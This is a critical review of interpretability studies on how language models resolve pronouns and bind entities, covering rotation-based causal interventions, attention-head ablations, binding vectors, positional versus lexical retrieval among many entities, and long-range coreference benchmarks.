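Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for rotation with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden values are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The base inputs are (0, 1) and the source inputs are (1, 1), so replacing the first base input with the first source input should change the output to "true".

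The hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Replacing only $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". This could mislead a researcher into concluding that the network doesn't represent the first input separately. Rotating the hidden values by 20 degrees turns them back into the inputs, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first entry with the source's gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28). These values add up to 1.88, so the answer is "true".

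In a real language model, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so the method learns it. Training adjusts only $R$, not the model's weights, so that the answer after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls such methods "what-then-where" because researchers first specify an algorithm and then search the network for it.

The original method requires researchers to choose how many entries to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made this number learnable, in a version they call Boundless DAS, and Trinley and colleagues used it. Each entry $i$ gets a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on two learned boundaries, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

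$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-c_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps large negative numbers to values near 0 and large positive numbers to values near 1. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharp the boundaries are, and Trinley and colleagues lowered it from 50 to 0.1 during training. Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 100. At a temperature of 50, entries 90 and 110 get weights of 0.47 and 0.41, so training can easily move the boundary past either of them. At 0.1, the weights are 1 and 0, so the method swaps entry 90 but not entry 110.

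### How high a score has to be

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If each of 100 swaps is predicted to change the answer from "they" to "she", and 78 do, the score is 0.78.

A score like that is hard to interpret without comparisons. Wu and colleagues studied how the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca determines whether a price lies between two limits. The two hypotheses they accepted scored 0.90 and 0.86, but two they rejected scored 0.70 and 0.72. At one position, the score fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

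The search can also produce a high score on its own. Alpaca's rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, which gives training a lot of freedom. When Wu and colleagues applied the method to an untrained model, it scored up to 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. On altered prompts, the score fell to 0. Flexible probes have the same problem. Trinley and colleagues report no comparison with random rotations or an untrained model, so the only substitute is to compare their own scores with each other.

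### Three datasets that pull the hypotheses apart

Three pronouns aren't enough to give the base and source texts six different predictions, so Trinley and colleagues built three datasets of 14,400 pairs each. In each dataset, two hypotheses predict the same pronoun for the source text and the remaining one predicts another. These are the predictions for their technician examples:

| Dataset isolates | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
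|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | she | she | he |
| Recency | he | she | he |
| Group binding | she | he | he |

The printed examples don't quite fit these labels. Each source text contains only one pronoun, the technician's, so recency should always predict the same pronoun as group binding. Instead, the recency labels match the distractor's pronoun in the base text. If the scoring used those labels, a swap that changed nothing would count as a success for recency whenever the model was already repeating the distractor's pronoun.

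Trinley and colleagues first searched every second layer of six models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, for the layer where each hypothesis scored best. The best scores ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. In Gemma-2-9B, group binding and recency both reached 1.00 at layer 10. The search can't show that the mechanisms are separate, because the hypotheses predict the same answer on some of the examples.

The layers are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper's text lists group binding, recency and stereotype at layers 8, 6 and 0, but a table of the search results lists them at 14, 16 and 14, and a later table at 8, 0 and 6. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three are at layer 8.

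### Recency stands apart

A stronger test takes the rotation learned for one hypothesis, freezes it and applies it to all three datasets. If the subspaces are distinct, each should do best on the dataset that isolates its own hypothesis. These are the scores for three of the six models:

| Model | Subspace learned for | Stereotype dataset | Recency dataset | Group-binding dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
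| Gemma-2-9B | Group binding | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| | Stereotype | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| | Recency | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Group binding | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | Stereotype | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| | Recency | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Group binding | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | Stereotype | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| | Recency | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Recency passes, since its subspace scored highest on the recency dataset in all six models, often by a wide margin. The possible problem with the labels can't fully explain this, at least in Gemma-2-9B, where the score was 0.99. That model answers about 80% of one-distractor texts correctly, so a swap that did nothing would rarely produce the distractor's pronoun.

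Group binding doesn't pass, because on the dataset that isolates it, its subspace wasn't the best in any of the six models and was the worst in four. Its scores mostly rise and fall with those of the stereotype subspace. Trinley and colleagues conclude that these two subspaces overlap while recency is distinct. That conclusion fits the numbers better than their summary of "three separable causal subspaces".

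The overlap makes sense because both hypotheses connect a pronoun with the word "technician", one through the story and the other through training. A single subspace for "the technician's pronoun" could serve both. More simply, the subspace might hold only a pronoun. The base and source texts in the printed examples are about the same technician, so the swap never has to transfer the occupation.

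Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that seemed to represent the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". But a second rotation split it into representations of the individual words, so the subspace held the pair of words rather than their relation. The same step could show whether the group-binding subspace contains a bound pair, two separate items or just "they".

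### A mixture of the three

Since no single hypothesis did best throughout, Trinley and colleagues combined them, an approach they took from work on how models retrieve one of many entities. Each possible answer $a$ gets a score, with $g$, $r$ and $s$ as the pronouns that group binding, recency and stereotype predict:

$$\text{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

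The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Recency and stereotype each have three weights, one per pronoun, and group binding has one. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In the technician example, suppose the weights are 1 for "they" (group binding), 2 for "she" (recency) and 1.5 for "he" (stereotype). The exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 4.48, which add up to 14.59. The mixture gives "they" about 19%, "she" 51% and "he" 31%. If the customer's pronoun were also "he" and the recency weight stayed at 2, the weights for "he" would add up to 3.5 and its probability would rise to 90%.

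Trinley and colleagues fitted the weights to the probabilities that ten models gave the three pronouns, and report that the mixture explains "91-99.5%" of model behaviour. This is easy to misread as a share of correctly predicted answers. It is actually a similarity between two probability distributions, calculated as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

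Here $P$ is the model's distribution, $Q$ is the mixture's, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence that ACDC uses to compare a circuit with the full model. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 and 1.

This measure is lenient. Suppose a model gives the three pronouns the probabilities from the example, with "she" most likely. A prediction that swapped the probabilities of "she" and "he" would rank the wrong pronoun first, yet its similarity would be about 0.96. A prediction of one third for each pronoun would score about 0.97.

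The fairest test of the mixture is therefore a comparison with simpler ones. Trinley and colleagues refitted it with one or two of the hypotheses left out:

| Model | All three | Without group binding | Recency only | Stereotype only | Group binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.960 | 0.991 | 0.908 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.953 | 0.975 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
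| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.933 | 0.946 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.870 | 0.700 |
| Average of all ten models | 0.963 | 0.961 | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.891 |

Many of the simpler mixtures score nearly as high as the full one. Recency alone averages 0.937, so the other two hypotheses together add less than 0.03. A score above 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that a model uses all three mechanisms.

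Leaving out group binding barely changes the score, and in OLMo-2-13B it improves it by 0.022. Trinley and colleagues conclude that group binding contributes little and can add noise. But the full mixture could match the smaller one by setting the weight for group binding to 0, so it can do worse only if the fitting stopped too early or carried over poorly to new examples. Differences of about 0.02, which are common in the table, may therefore reflect the fitting rather than the model.

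The comparison is also biased against group binding. Removing recency and stereotype takes away six of the seven weights, including every weight that can capture a general preference for one pronoun. Some models have such a preference. With one distractor, OLMo-2-7B answered correctly in 98.8% of the texts where the right pronoun was "he" and in 4.9% of those where it was "they".

A large role for recency in the mixture may also mean that a model avoids the latest pronoun rather than repeating it, because the formula allows negative weights. The latest pronoun, the distractor's, is always wrong. With weights of −2 for recency, −2 for stereotype and 0 for group binding, the mixture gives "they" 79% in the technician example. A model that reliably avoids the distractor's pronoun, perhaps because it has bound the right one to the technician, could therefore appear to be governed by recency.

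The mixture doesn't test the subspaces either, because Trinley and colleagues collected the probabilities by patching whole vectors, without the learned rotations. In the models with at least 32 billion parameters, they patched at the last layer where the base text's pronoun still dominated, so those probabilities may mostly reflect the answers the models would give without patching.

### Copying a word or copying a token

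To find the components involved, Trinley and colleagues examined attention heads. They built on a distinction from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), which found that models copy text by two routes. Token-copying heads attend to the next token and copy it, while concept-copying heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues distinguished token-copying heads from heads that carry more than the next token. To find the second kind, they patched each head's output at the position just before a word was due to appear again. For a word like "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", they measured whether the patch made "ax" more likely one step later, after "w". To find token-copying heads, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next one.

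They then removed the top heads of each kind from Llama-2-7B. Without concept-copying heads, the model got worse at giving translations, synonyms and antonyms of listed words but could still copy text. Without token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, though it could still translate. When they removed 32 token-copying heads and prompted the model to copy a sentence, it paraphrased the sentence instead.

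Trinley and colleagues propose that group binding and stereotype use concept copying, because both retrieve a pronoun that belongs to an occupation, while recency uses token copying. That would explain why the group-binding and stereotype subspaces overlap. The analogy is loose, because "he", "she" and "they" are single tokens, and Feucht and colleagues found that the two copying routes are less separate for single-token words. Trinley and colleagues also identified their attention heads using new prompts about technicians and customers, so nobody has shown that these heads copy concepts in general.

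Their prompts contain the same sentences in two orders, with either the technician or the customer first. They patched each head from one order to the other, ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a chosen pronoun, and then set the top heads to zero in a new set of prompts:

| Model | Concept-copying heads removed | Accuracy | Token-copying heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
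| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |

Each test set has only 50 prompts, so one prompt changes accuracy by 0.02, but the largest effects are far too big to be chance. Removing 11 heads from OLMo-2-1B cut its correct answers from 47 to 8, while removing 11 random heads lowered its accuracy by only 0.07. The resulting accuracy of 0.16 is also well below the one-third expected from guessing. Without these heads, the model must therefore be biased toward some wrong pronoun, quite possibly the most recent one, but Trinley and colleagues don't report which.

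Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. Removing its top concept-copying heads lowered accuracy by 0.04, the same drop as removing random heads. Its concept route may involve many heads, as Trinley and colleagues suggest, or backup heads may take over, as they do in GPT-2 small when its name movers are removed.

Surprisingly, removing one token-copying head raised Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from 23 to 45. Llama-3.1-8B also improved, by 0.28 when calculated from its two reported accuracies, although the paper gives the gain as 0.40. Trinley and colleagues see this as competition between the routes, in which the model favors the technician's own pronoun once the head that repeats the latest pronoun is removed.

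However, their example of a token-copying prompt doesn't fit that explanation. It mentions the customer ("she") first and the technician ("he") second, so "he" is both the technician's pronoun and the latest one. Recency and group binding favour the same answer here, so removing a head that repeats the latest pronoun should hurt performance or have no effect. One head in Qwen2.5-7B clearly suppresses the right answer in these prompts, but it may do so for another reason.

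The concept-copying result has a similar gap. OLMo-2-1B gets 94% of these 50 prompts right but only 42.8% of ordinary texts with one distractor, so the prompts must be unusually easy for it. In the printed example, the right answer is "he", which is also the model's default for every occupation, so the 11 heads could be carrying that default rather than anything from the story. Prompts in which the technician is "she" and the customer is "he" would test this, because the default would then be wrong.

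## Many candidates: how models retrieve one entity among twenty

The texts about the technician and the customer mention only two people. Researchers have also studied how models find one entity among as many as twenty, but they used questions such as "Who loves pie?" instead of pronouns. Applying their results to pronouns is therefore an inference.

To answer "Who loves pie?", a model has to retrieve the person the text links to pie. It has to do the same to work out who "she" is in "She took the pie out of the oven" if the text mentions several women and only Ann has a pie. "Pie" identifies one person, so the model doesn't need to rank the candidates to answer the question. But "she" by itself fits every woman in the text. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a linguistic account on which "she" selects the most prominent female referent, as determined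 by the preceding text.

### Binding vectors

The work on long lists grew out of experiments with two or three entities. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, tested LLaMA-30B on texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city. To say that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model must track which country goes with which person.

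They proposed that the model adds a tag, the binding vector, to the vectors of both items in a pair. For country $a$ in pair number $k$, the vector is

$$\Gamma_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $f_A(a)$ represents the country and $b_A(k)$ is the tag. Names have matching tags of their own. The tag depends only on the pair's number, so the first country gets the same one whether it is France or Peru. This makes it possible to estimate the difference between two tags by averaging over many texts.

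Exchanging the tags of France and Thailand made the model place Alice in Bangkok, as expected under the proposal. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' tags as well restored it to at least 97%, also as expected, and random vectors of the same length had no effect. Changing the position information of the two names or countries made little difference, so the tags aren't simply positions in the text.

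Tags estimated from one task often worked in another. On the country task with three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own tags gave 88%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave 47%. This transfer between tasks is the best reason to suspect that models might use the same tags for pronouns, though none of the tasks tested that. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

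Tags that are close together are hard for the model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly the same tag, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance. With twenty pairs, the tags could be crowded enough to cause similar errors.

Such tags may depend more on the training data than on the transformer design. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and found that diverse data led to this kind of binding mechanism and that the architecture made no difference.

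### From tags to lookbacks

An earlier study led by Nikhil Prakash, *Fine-tuning enhances existing mechanisms* (2024), looked for the attention heads that use this information. The texts ended in a query such as "Box 2 contains the". As Tang and colleagues summarise the result, four groups of heads pass information along in steps:

1. At the first "2", heads collect the position of the object in that box, such as a jar.
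2. At the "2" in the query, heads attend to the first "2" and copy that position.
3. At the last word, heads copy it from the "2" in the query.
4. Later heads at the last word use it to attend to "jar" and raise that word's score.

The model passes on the answer's location and copies the answer only at the end. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call this pattern a lookback. The model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word alongside the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later word where the model needs the payload. In an attention head, the pointer produces the query, the address produces a matching key, and the head copies the payload through the value.

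They tested this on Llama-3-70B-Instruct with stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model was asked a question whose answer was coffee. A second story reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so the answer was the first drink, tea. They patched the vector at the last token from the second story into the first. At layers 34 to 52, this changed the model's answer from coffee to beer, which was wrong for both stories. The patched vector must have carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the story that received it. After layer 56, the same patch produced tea, so by then the model had retrieved the word itself.

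### Three ways to find Ann's drink

With two or three groups of entities, the order in which they appear explains the results well. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked whether this still holds for up to twenty. They distinguish three kinds of information that the last token could carry:

- **Positional:** the place of the group in the list, such as "the second group".
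- **Lexical:** the entity named in the question, such as "Ann". The model then looks for whatever the text ties to Ann.
- **Reflexive:** a pointer to the answer itself, such as "the word *pie* in this text". The model still has to find that word before it can answer.

Normally all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the last token's vector from one text into another:

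| | Who loves what, in order | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the patch | Ann: ale; Joe: jam; Pete: pie; Tim: tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Supplies the patch | Joe: ale; Ann: pie; Pete: jam; Tim: tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

In the text that supplies the patch, Ann is in the second group and the answer is "pie". If the patched vector carries "second group", the model should answer "jam", because Joe and jam are second in the receiving text. If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should find that word in Pete's group and answer "pie". If the patch has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

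### Why left-to-right models need a pointer to the answer

Lexical retrieval works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim". When the model reads "tea", it can attend back to "Tim" and store his name at the "tea" token as an address. A later search for "Tim" leads to "tea".

The answer to "Who loves tea?" is "Tim", so the model would need to store the address "tea" at "Tim". But a left-to-right model processes "Tim" before "tea" and can't go back to add the address. It can instead store a pointer to Tim at "tea". When "tea" appears in the question, the model attends to the earlier "tea", copies the pointer and uses it to find Tim.

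Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the model could instead be storing Tim's name at "tea" and copying it directly, without a pointer. They changed the text that supplies the patch so that its answer, for instance "cod", didn't occur in the receiving text. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", so the vector did not yet contain the answer. Patching one layer later did produce "cod", so the model can name something absent from the receiving text and was not merely suppressing such answers at the earlier layer.

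Attention-blocking experiments also support this account. When the answer came first in its group, preventing the question word from attending to its earlier copy and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came later, accuracy was still 90% even with the question word's attention to every entity in the list blocked. A lexical search doesn't require attention to those entities, because the question already contains the word to search for.

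A pronoun's antecedent often comes before the details that identify it. In "Ann baked a pie", the vector at "Ann" can't contain information about the pie, so a model that has to find Ann from a later mention of the pie would need a pointer or something similar.

### Sharp at the ends, blurred in the middle

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, but ran only two of the models on every task and only two of the tasks on every model.

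With twenty groups, positional information almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, the answer matched the exact patched position only about 20% of the time, and the other two mechanisms became more important. Lexical retrieval contributed most when the answer was the last item in its group, and reflexive retrieval when it was the first. Many of the answers that none of the three mechanisms predicted came from groups near the patched position, and such answers became rarer with distance, so the positional information seemed to be approximate.

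The number of groups appears to cause the blurring. Positional retrieval in the middle of the list weakened steadily as the number rose from 3 to 20. More groups also make the text longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler to match the length of a twenty-group list. The pattern hardly changed, so length can't be the main cause.

These results come from patched models in which the three kinds of information contradict each other, so they don't show how often an unpatched model gives a neighbour's answer. When the positional information agreed with the lexical or reflexive information, the model consistently answered correctly.

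### What 95% agreement means

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive information point to. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

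Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 10 and the curve has a width of 0.5 at the end of the list and 3 in the middle. Without the other two terms, the last of twenty groups gets 99% of the probability when the curve points to it. The tenth gets only 10% when the curve points to it, barely more than its neighbours. If the lexical term then adds 5 to the tenth group's score, its probability rises to 94%.

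The reported agreement of 95% is the Jensen–Shannon similarity that Trinley and colleagues also used, not a share of correctly predicted answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues calculated it on averages over 150 patched runs, which hide the variation between individual texts. These are the scores for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on sentences like "John performed rock music on the piano":

| Formula | Answer is the person | Answer is the style | Answer is the instrument |
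|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The measure is less lenient here than it was for three pronouns, because spreading the probability evenly over twenty groups scores only about 0.5. Leaving out a mechanism also lowers the score much more than it did in the pronoun study, at least for some kinds of answer. The evidence that the model mixes several mechanisms is therefore considerably stronger. In the column for the person, which is the closest to finding an antecedent, the reflexive pointer matters a lot and the lexical term hardly matters.

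The same mechanisms remained when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, lengthening the text to as much as about 10,000 tokens. The mix of mechanisms changed little as the text grew tenfold. With still more filler, lexical retrieval weakened and positional information became more blurred, especially for groups early in the text.

### Errors in intact models

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how often models answer such questions correctly without patching. They gave each model a list of names with a task assigned to each, then asked for one person's task. When the list had eight names, eight small models answered between 27% and 96% of the questions correctly, with a median of 54%.

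They also measured how many names it takes for accuracy to fall more than halfway from its single-name level to chance. For the older Pythia models, this number stayed between 3 and 6, even as model size grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The newer Qwen2.5-3B reached 24, the highest number in the test. All of these models are small by current standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how many names a current chatbot can handle.

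The errors Ravulapalli and Chadha found only partly fit the account of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. A name's place in the list helped predict whether the model would make a mistake. But the model's wrong answers were neighbouring names no more often than chance, and accuracy was highest at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end. Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of names near the end. They also caution that the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Still, their result is a reason not to assume that natural errors fall on neighbouring names just because patched answers do.

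### Newer models rely less on position

How much a model relies on position also depends on its design. Many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so attention can depend on the distance between tokens. Some newer models use different versions in different layers or leave it out of some layers.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, using twenty entities. Positional retrieval was the most common of the three mechanisms in every model that used rotary encoding throughout, while either lexical or reflexive retrieval was the most common in every model with a mixed design. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the share that matched positional retrieval ranged from 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B.

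These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models that differed only in their attention layers. Restricting some layers to nearby text did not reduce the reliance on position. When the layers that attend to the whole text also had their position encoding removed, the ratio of positional to other retrieval fell from 0.30 to 0.14.

The change made the model worse at choosing between similar entries. In the test, a model had to find the value stored under one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys shared no words, the model with rotary encoding throughout got 97% right and the mixed model got 88%. When the keys shared two words, the scores fell to 85% and 57%. The mixed model did much better than the fully rotary model when it had to return several values, scoring 81% against 35%.

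The two kinds of information may also occupy different parts of the vectors that attention compares. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers one subspace for the order of the entities and another for the word in the question.

### What this predicts for "she" among twenty women

Suppose a text introduces twenty women, each with a different dish, and continues with "she". In the invented example above, a lexical match added 5 to one group's score and raised its probability from 10% to 94%. But "she" matches all twenty women, and adding 5 to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the tenth woman stays at 10%. If most of the twenty were men, the match would at least rule out the men.

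A reflexive pointer doesn't solve the problem either, because the model needs something specific to retrieve the right one. An earlier "she" could provide it if the model had already stored a pointer to one woman there. Position can help only if something else in the text, such as prominence, indicates which woman is meant. If pronouns use the same mechanisms, this leads to four predictions:

- Models should find antecedents at the beginning and end of the list more reliably than those in the middle.
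- When they choose the wrong woman, she should often be next to the right one in the list.
- Adding another woman should do more harm than adding a man, even if the text stays the same length.
- A unique detail, such as "she took the pie out of the oven", should remove most of the difficulty once the model has read it.

The prediction about neighbours is the most informative, because a simple preference for recent or prominent people would also favour the ends of the list, and a unique detail would help under almost any account. Ravulapalli and Chadha's results make the prediction about neighbours uncertain. Models with mixed designs might also find "she" harder than older models do, since they rely more on content and all twenty women match the pronoun equally well. This suggestion goes well beyond the evidence, though, because the similar keys in that experiment still had a unique correct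 match.

A limited search found no experiment, from 2026 or earlier, that tests these predictions. The closest is the pronoun study by Trinley and colleagues, which adapted the mixture formula of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. That study included at most one other person, always with a different pronoun, so the models never had to choose between two people with the same pronoun. Sorodoc and colleagues found that their probes became much less accurate when the text contained a pronoun for someone else of the same gender, but they didn't vary the number of such people.

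A direct test could use the patching method almost unchanged. Two texts would list the same twenty women in different orders, followed by "She took the pie out of the oven. The pronoun she refers to". Patching the last token from one text into the other would show whether that token carries a woman's place in the list, the pie, or a pointer to a particular woman. Replacing the sentence about the pie with "She smiled" would show what the model uses when nothing in the sentence identifies her.

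## Antecedents far back in the text

Suppose a story introduces Mary on its first page and ends ten pages later with "She locked the door". The pages in between add tokens for the model to search and other women who could be "she", which should both make the antecedent harder to find. They also mention Mary again, which makes it easier, because the latest "Mary" or "she" may be only a sentence away. Longer texts usually have more of all three, so if accuracy changes with length, we can't tell from that alone which one caused the change.

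Some experiments with shorter texts have the same problem. Each extra distractor sentence in the technician texts adds tokens and also mentions the wrong person again. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used filler to separate length from the number of entities and found that the number of entities mattered more than length, but they tested names and drinks rather than pronouns.

### Long documents with short links

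In ordinary prose, most pronouns have an antecedent close by, however long the text is. *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature* (2019) measured this distance in excerpts from 100 novels. The median pronoun had its nearest antecedent two mentions back, and 95% of pronouns had one within nine mentions. By comparison, 95% of names had one within about 78 mentions.

Those excerpts are only about 2,000 tokens each, too short to contain very long links. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (Bourgois and Poibeau, 2025) annotates every character mention in three complete French novels, which total about 285,000 tokens. The mentions of a single character span 17,529 tokens on average, and in one case 115,369. Yet 95% of pronouns are within seven mentions of their nearest antecedent, or roughly 50 tokens, since the novels contain about one character mention every seven tokens.

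Coreference chains that span a lot of text do so mainly because they contain many mentions. *How to Evaluate Coreference in Literary Texts?* (2024) reports an average of 4.1 mentions per chain in OntoNotes, the corpus used to test BERT's attention heads, and 83 in the novel *Manon Lescaut*.

Annotation practices can also remove long links. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) notes that some projects link mentions only within a window of 13 sentences, while others, including OntoNotes, split long documents into parts. *Longtonotes* (2022) rejoined the parts of OntoNotes documents, which raised the longest distance between a mention and its antecedent from 4,885 to 11,473 tokens. In the rejoined documents, 178 mentions were more than 5,000 tokens from their antecedent. These counts include names, which probably account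 for most of the very long links.

So a model rarely has to link "she" directly to a name like "Mary" 10,000 tokens back. It could attend to the previous "she" and copy information about Mary from there, if an earlier step has already put it there. This would fit the earlier finding that probes for antecedents often pick another pronoun. But copying would also pass on mistakes. If the model wrongly links one "she" to Anna, it could also misread every later "she" that relies on that one.

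Bourgois and Poibeau's results show how much damage a few wrong links can do. Their system picks an antecedent for each mention using vectors from a French masked model, and they scored it with three standard measures, including MUC and B³. MUC counts correct links, while B³ measures how well each mention's predicted chain matches the true one. Suppose a text mentions two women 50 times each, and a system gets every link right except one that joins the two chains. Of its 99 links, 98 are correct, so its MUC precision is 99%, but its B³ precision is 50% because, for every mention, half of the joined chain refers to the other woman.

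| Texts | Tokens per text | MUC | B³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test excerpts | 2,000 | 92.4 | 70.7 |
| Three complete novels | 93,019 | 96.6 | 52.4 |

Errors would accumulate in this pattern even if individual links stayed accurate, although the texts also differ in ways other than length. Distance itself caused few of the errors. Across the novels and a larger set of excerpts, the true antecedent was too far back for the system to consider in only 2% of cases. In another 10%, it was close enough to consider, but the system chose wrongly.

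### Following characters through a novel

Novák and colleagues organised a shared task, a competition in which teams run coreference systems on the same texts. The 2026 edition covered 19 languages and added datasets with long-range entities, where an entity's range is the number of words between its first and last mention. In the added French novels, 5% of entities have ranges above 11,583 words. In most of the other datasets, the corresponding threshold is below 1,100.

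The best system, an ensemble of seven models trained for coreference, had an average F1 of 77.1. The best system in the track for large language models scored 74.3, narrowing the gap between the two approaches from 13 points the year before to less than 3. The top two systems in that track, LatticeNLP and UWB, both used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, and their overall scores differed by half a point. But on documents with the longest-range entities, LatticeNLP's score held steady while UWB's fell by about 15 points. On the French novels, LatticeNLP scored 80.2 and UWB scored 60.5.

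LatticeNLP's advantage didn't come from processing more text at once. It processed each document six sentences at a time, with at most 3,072 tokens of input. UWB could take in 55,000 tokens, although its team used a moving window for the French and Dutch novels to save costs. A system can evidently follow a character through a novel without processing the first and last mentions together, as long as it carries the right labels forward.

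Despite its score, LatticeNLP may not have recovered the longest chains. Its entities in the French test texts had much shorter ranges than the annotated ones, so it probably broke some chains into pieces. UWB's entities had ranges that were too long, with a 95% limit of 9,370 words compared with 4,435 in the annotations, which suggests that it merged different characters.

These results are only indirect evidence about pronouns, because the scores combine pronouns with names and other noun phrases, and language and genre vary along with range. The systems also learned from annotated coreference chains. One team instead prompted Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 without training it and scored 46.2, below the organisers' baseline of 54.5.

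### Does attention weaken with distance?

*Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (Pandit and Hou, 2021) measured how attention between related expressions changes with distance. The paper studied bridging rather than pronoun coreference. In bridging, one expression depends on another for its meaning but refers to something different. For example, if a text mentions Poland and then "the economy", readers understand this as Poland's economy.

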